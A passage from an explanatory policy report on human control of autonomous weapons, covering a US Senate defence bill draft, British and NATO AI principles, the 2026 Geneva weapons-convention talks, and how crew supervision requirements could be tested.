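This goes further than the directive, under which officials can approve a weapon that nobody supervises. But a system that allows supervision may still run unsupervised. The draft also does not require adjustable levels of automation. A fallback to manual control is of little use if the crew has never practised it or if 20 missiles are approaching at once.

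The records could be more valuable, because investigators of a strike like the one on Minab could use them to see what the software had relied on, rather than depend on unnamed officials. The draft would also set up a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which the public record on Patriot lacks.

The committee's draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the office's proposed budget was two-thirds lower than before.

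The draft would also write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change it by rewriting its own directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer credit this to an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly and report that it would effectively override the revision Trump had ordered. The Arms Control Association traces most of the text to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts taken from Kelly's.

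It is uncertain how much of this will become law. In October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's version. In a later text dated 8 December, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the procurement and research titles include standards for autonomous defences against small drones (section 113) and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels (section 226). No section heading in those two titles matches the committee's general framework, but negotiators may not have dropped it, since rules for the whole department could just as well be in a later part of the bill.

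### Britain and NATO

British policy covers more kinds of system than the American directive. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across defence, including software that only gives advice. It implements principles the ministry published in 2022, which require clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. The people concerned must also have an appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways of achieving that understanding. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, Britain promises "context-appropriate human involvement".

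In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. The "explainability and traceability" principle requires AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent. The "governability" principle requires that people be able to take steps, such as switching a system off, when it behaves in unintended ways. The governability principle closely follows the Pentagon's own, and member states have to turn it into detailed requirements.

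The British approach would probably give more protection to an officer using a target list, since its rules at least apply to the list. A weapon designer would learn more from the American directive because it specifies what the display has to make clear. None of these rules covers when a commander needs consent mode and when veto mode is enough.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. By 2025 the chair's working draft for a possible agreement called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording combines two positions. The United States prefers "judgement", because a person can judge an attack properly without controlling the weapon after launch. Many other states and the International Committee of the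 Red Cross (ICRC) want "control", which suggests some continuing power over what the weapon does. The draft also included practical measures, such as limits on the types of target and on how long and over what area a weapon could operate.

The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The legal news service Jurist reports that the parties instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. The parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

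| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary, non-binding norms |
| Russia | Existing law already covers these weapons; also objected on procedure |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding protocol |
| ICRC | Binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" |

The conference works by consensus, so the opponents could block a treaty mandate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, although being open to negotiations commits a government to very little. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it as watered down. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the experts now have an instrument to write, but any major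 military power can still refuse to make it binding.

### Is "appropriate" too flexible?

In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States defended its wording by arguing that the right level of human judgement varies between weapons and situations, and even between functions of the same weapon. This fits much of the research on automation. A rule that a person must approve every shot would suit planners who have weeks to check a building, but a crew with 100 seconds to stop a missile could lose their ship because of it.

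Critics reply that almost any arrangement can pass as "appropriate". Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision imposed no major new limits but turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even the term "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. Under the directive, the approvals a weapon needs depend on how officials classify it.

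The phrase alone rules out very little, as critics say, but a stricter one would not necessarily do better. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "meaningful human control", and under a rule that "a person must approve", that person may approve everything. Flexible wording is easier to defend when officials have to record which level they chose for each situation, why, and what evidence they had that crews could manage it. The senior reviews may well require this, but they are secret, and the main defensive weapons are exempt from them.

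### What a test could measure

Most of these requirements are specific enough to test, but a manufacturer could also satisfy the words of many of them without helping the crew much:

| Requirement | What a test could measure | What might pass on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Show what the operator must do and what the system will do | How often crews correctly predict what will happen if they do nothing | A label on the screen |
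| Feedback on system status | Time taken to notice that an input such as IFF has failed | A warning light that nobody notices |
| Procedures to switch functions on and off | Speed and mistakes when the crew is busy | A switch that works |
| A way to intervene | Wrong shots stopped in time, and right ones blocked | An abort button |
| Fallback to manual control | Performance just after the automation stops | A manual mode that nobody practises |
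| Records of target selection | Whether an outsider can work out why the system chose a target | A log that only its maker can read |
| Appropriate understanding | Whether users get better at telling right advice from wrong | High ratings for trust |
| Appropriate human judgement | No single measure | A signature |

Testing people properly takes many trials. If the standard is that crews must stop at least nine in ten wrong shots, a test showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require them to stop 29 in a row, or to miss no more than one in 46. As in the laboratory experiments, testers would have to plant most of these mistakes. The result would apply only to the level of automation and the display tested, so testing four levels would require at least 116 mistakes.

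The directive gives no figures for acceptable risk or reliability. It has a senior research official oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Choosing a figure such as nine in ten would therefore be a military judgement about how many wrong shots are tolerable, and the figure would need to be higher for a weapon used near an air lane than for one used in empty sea.
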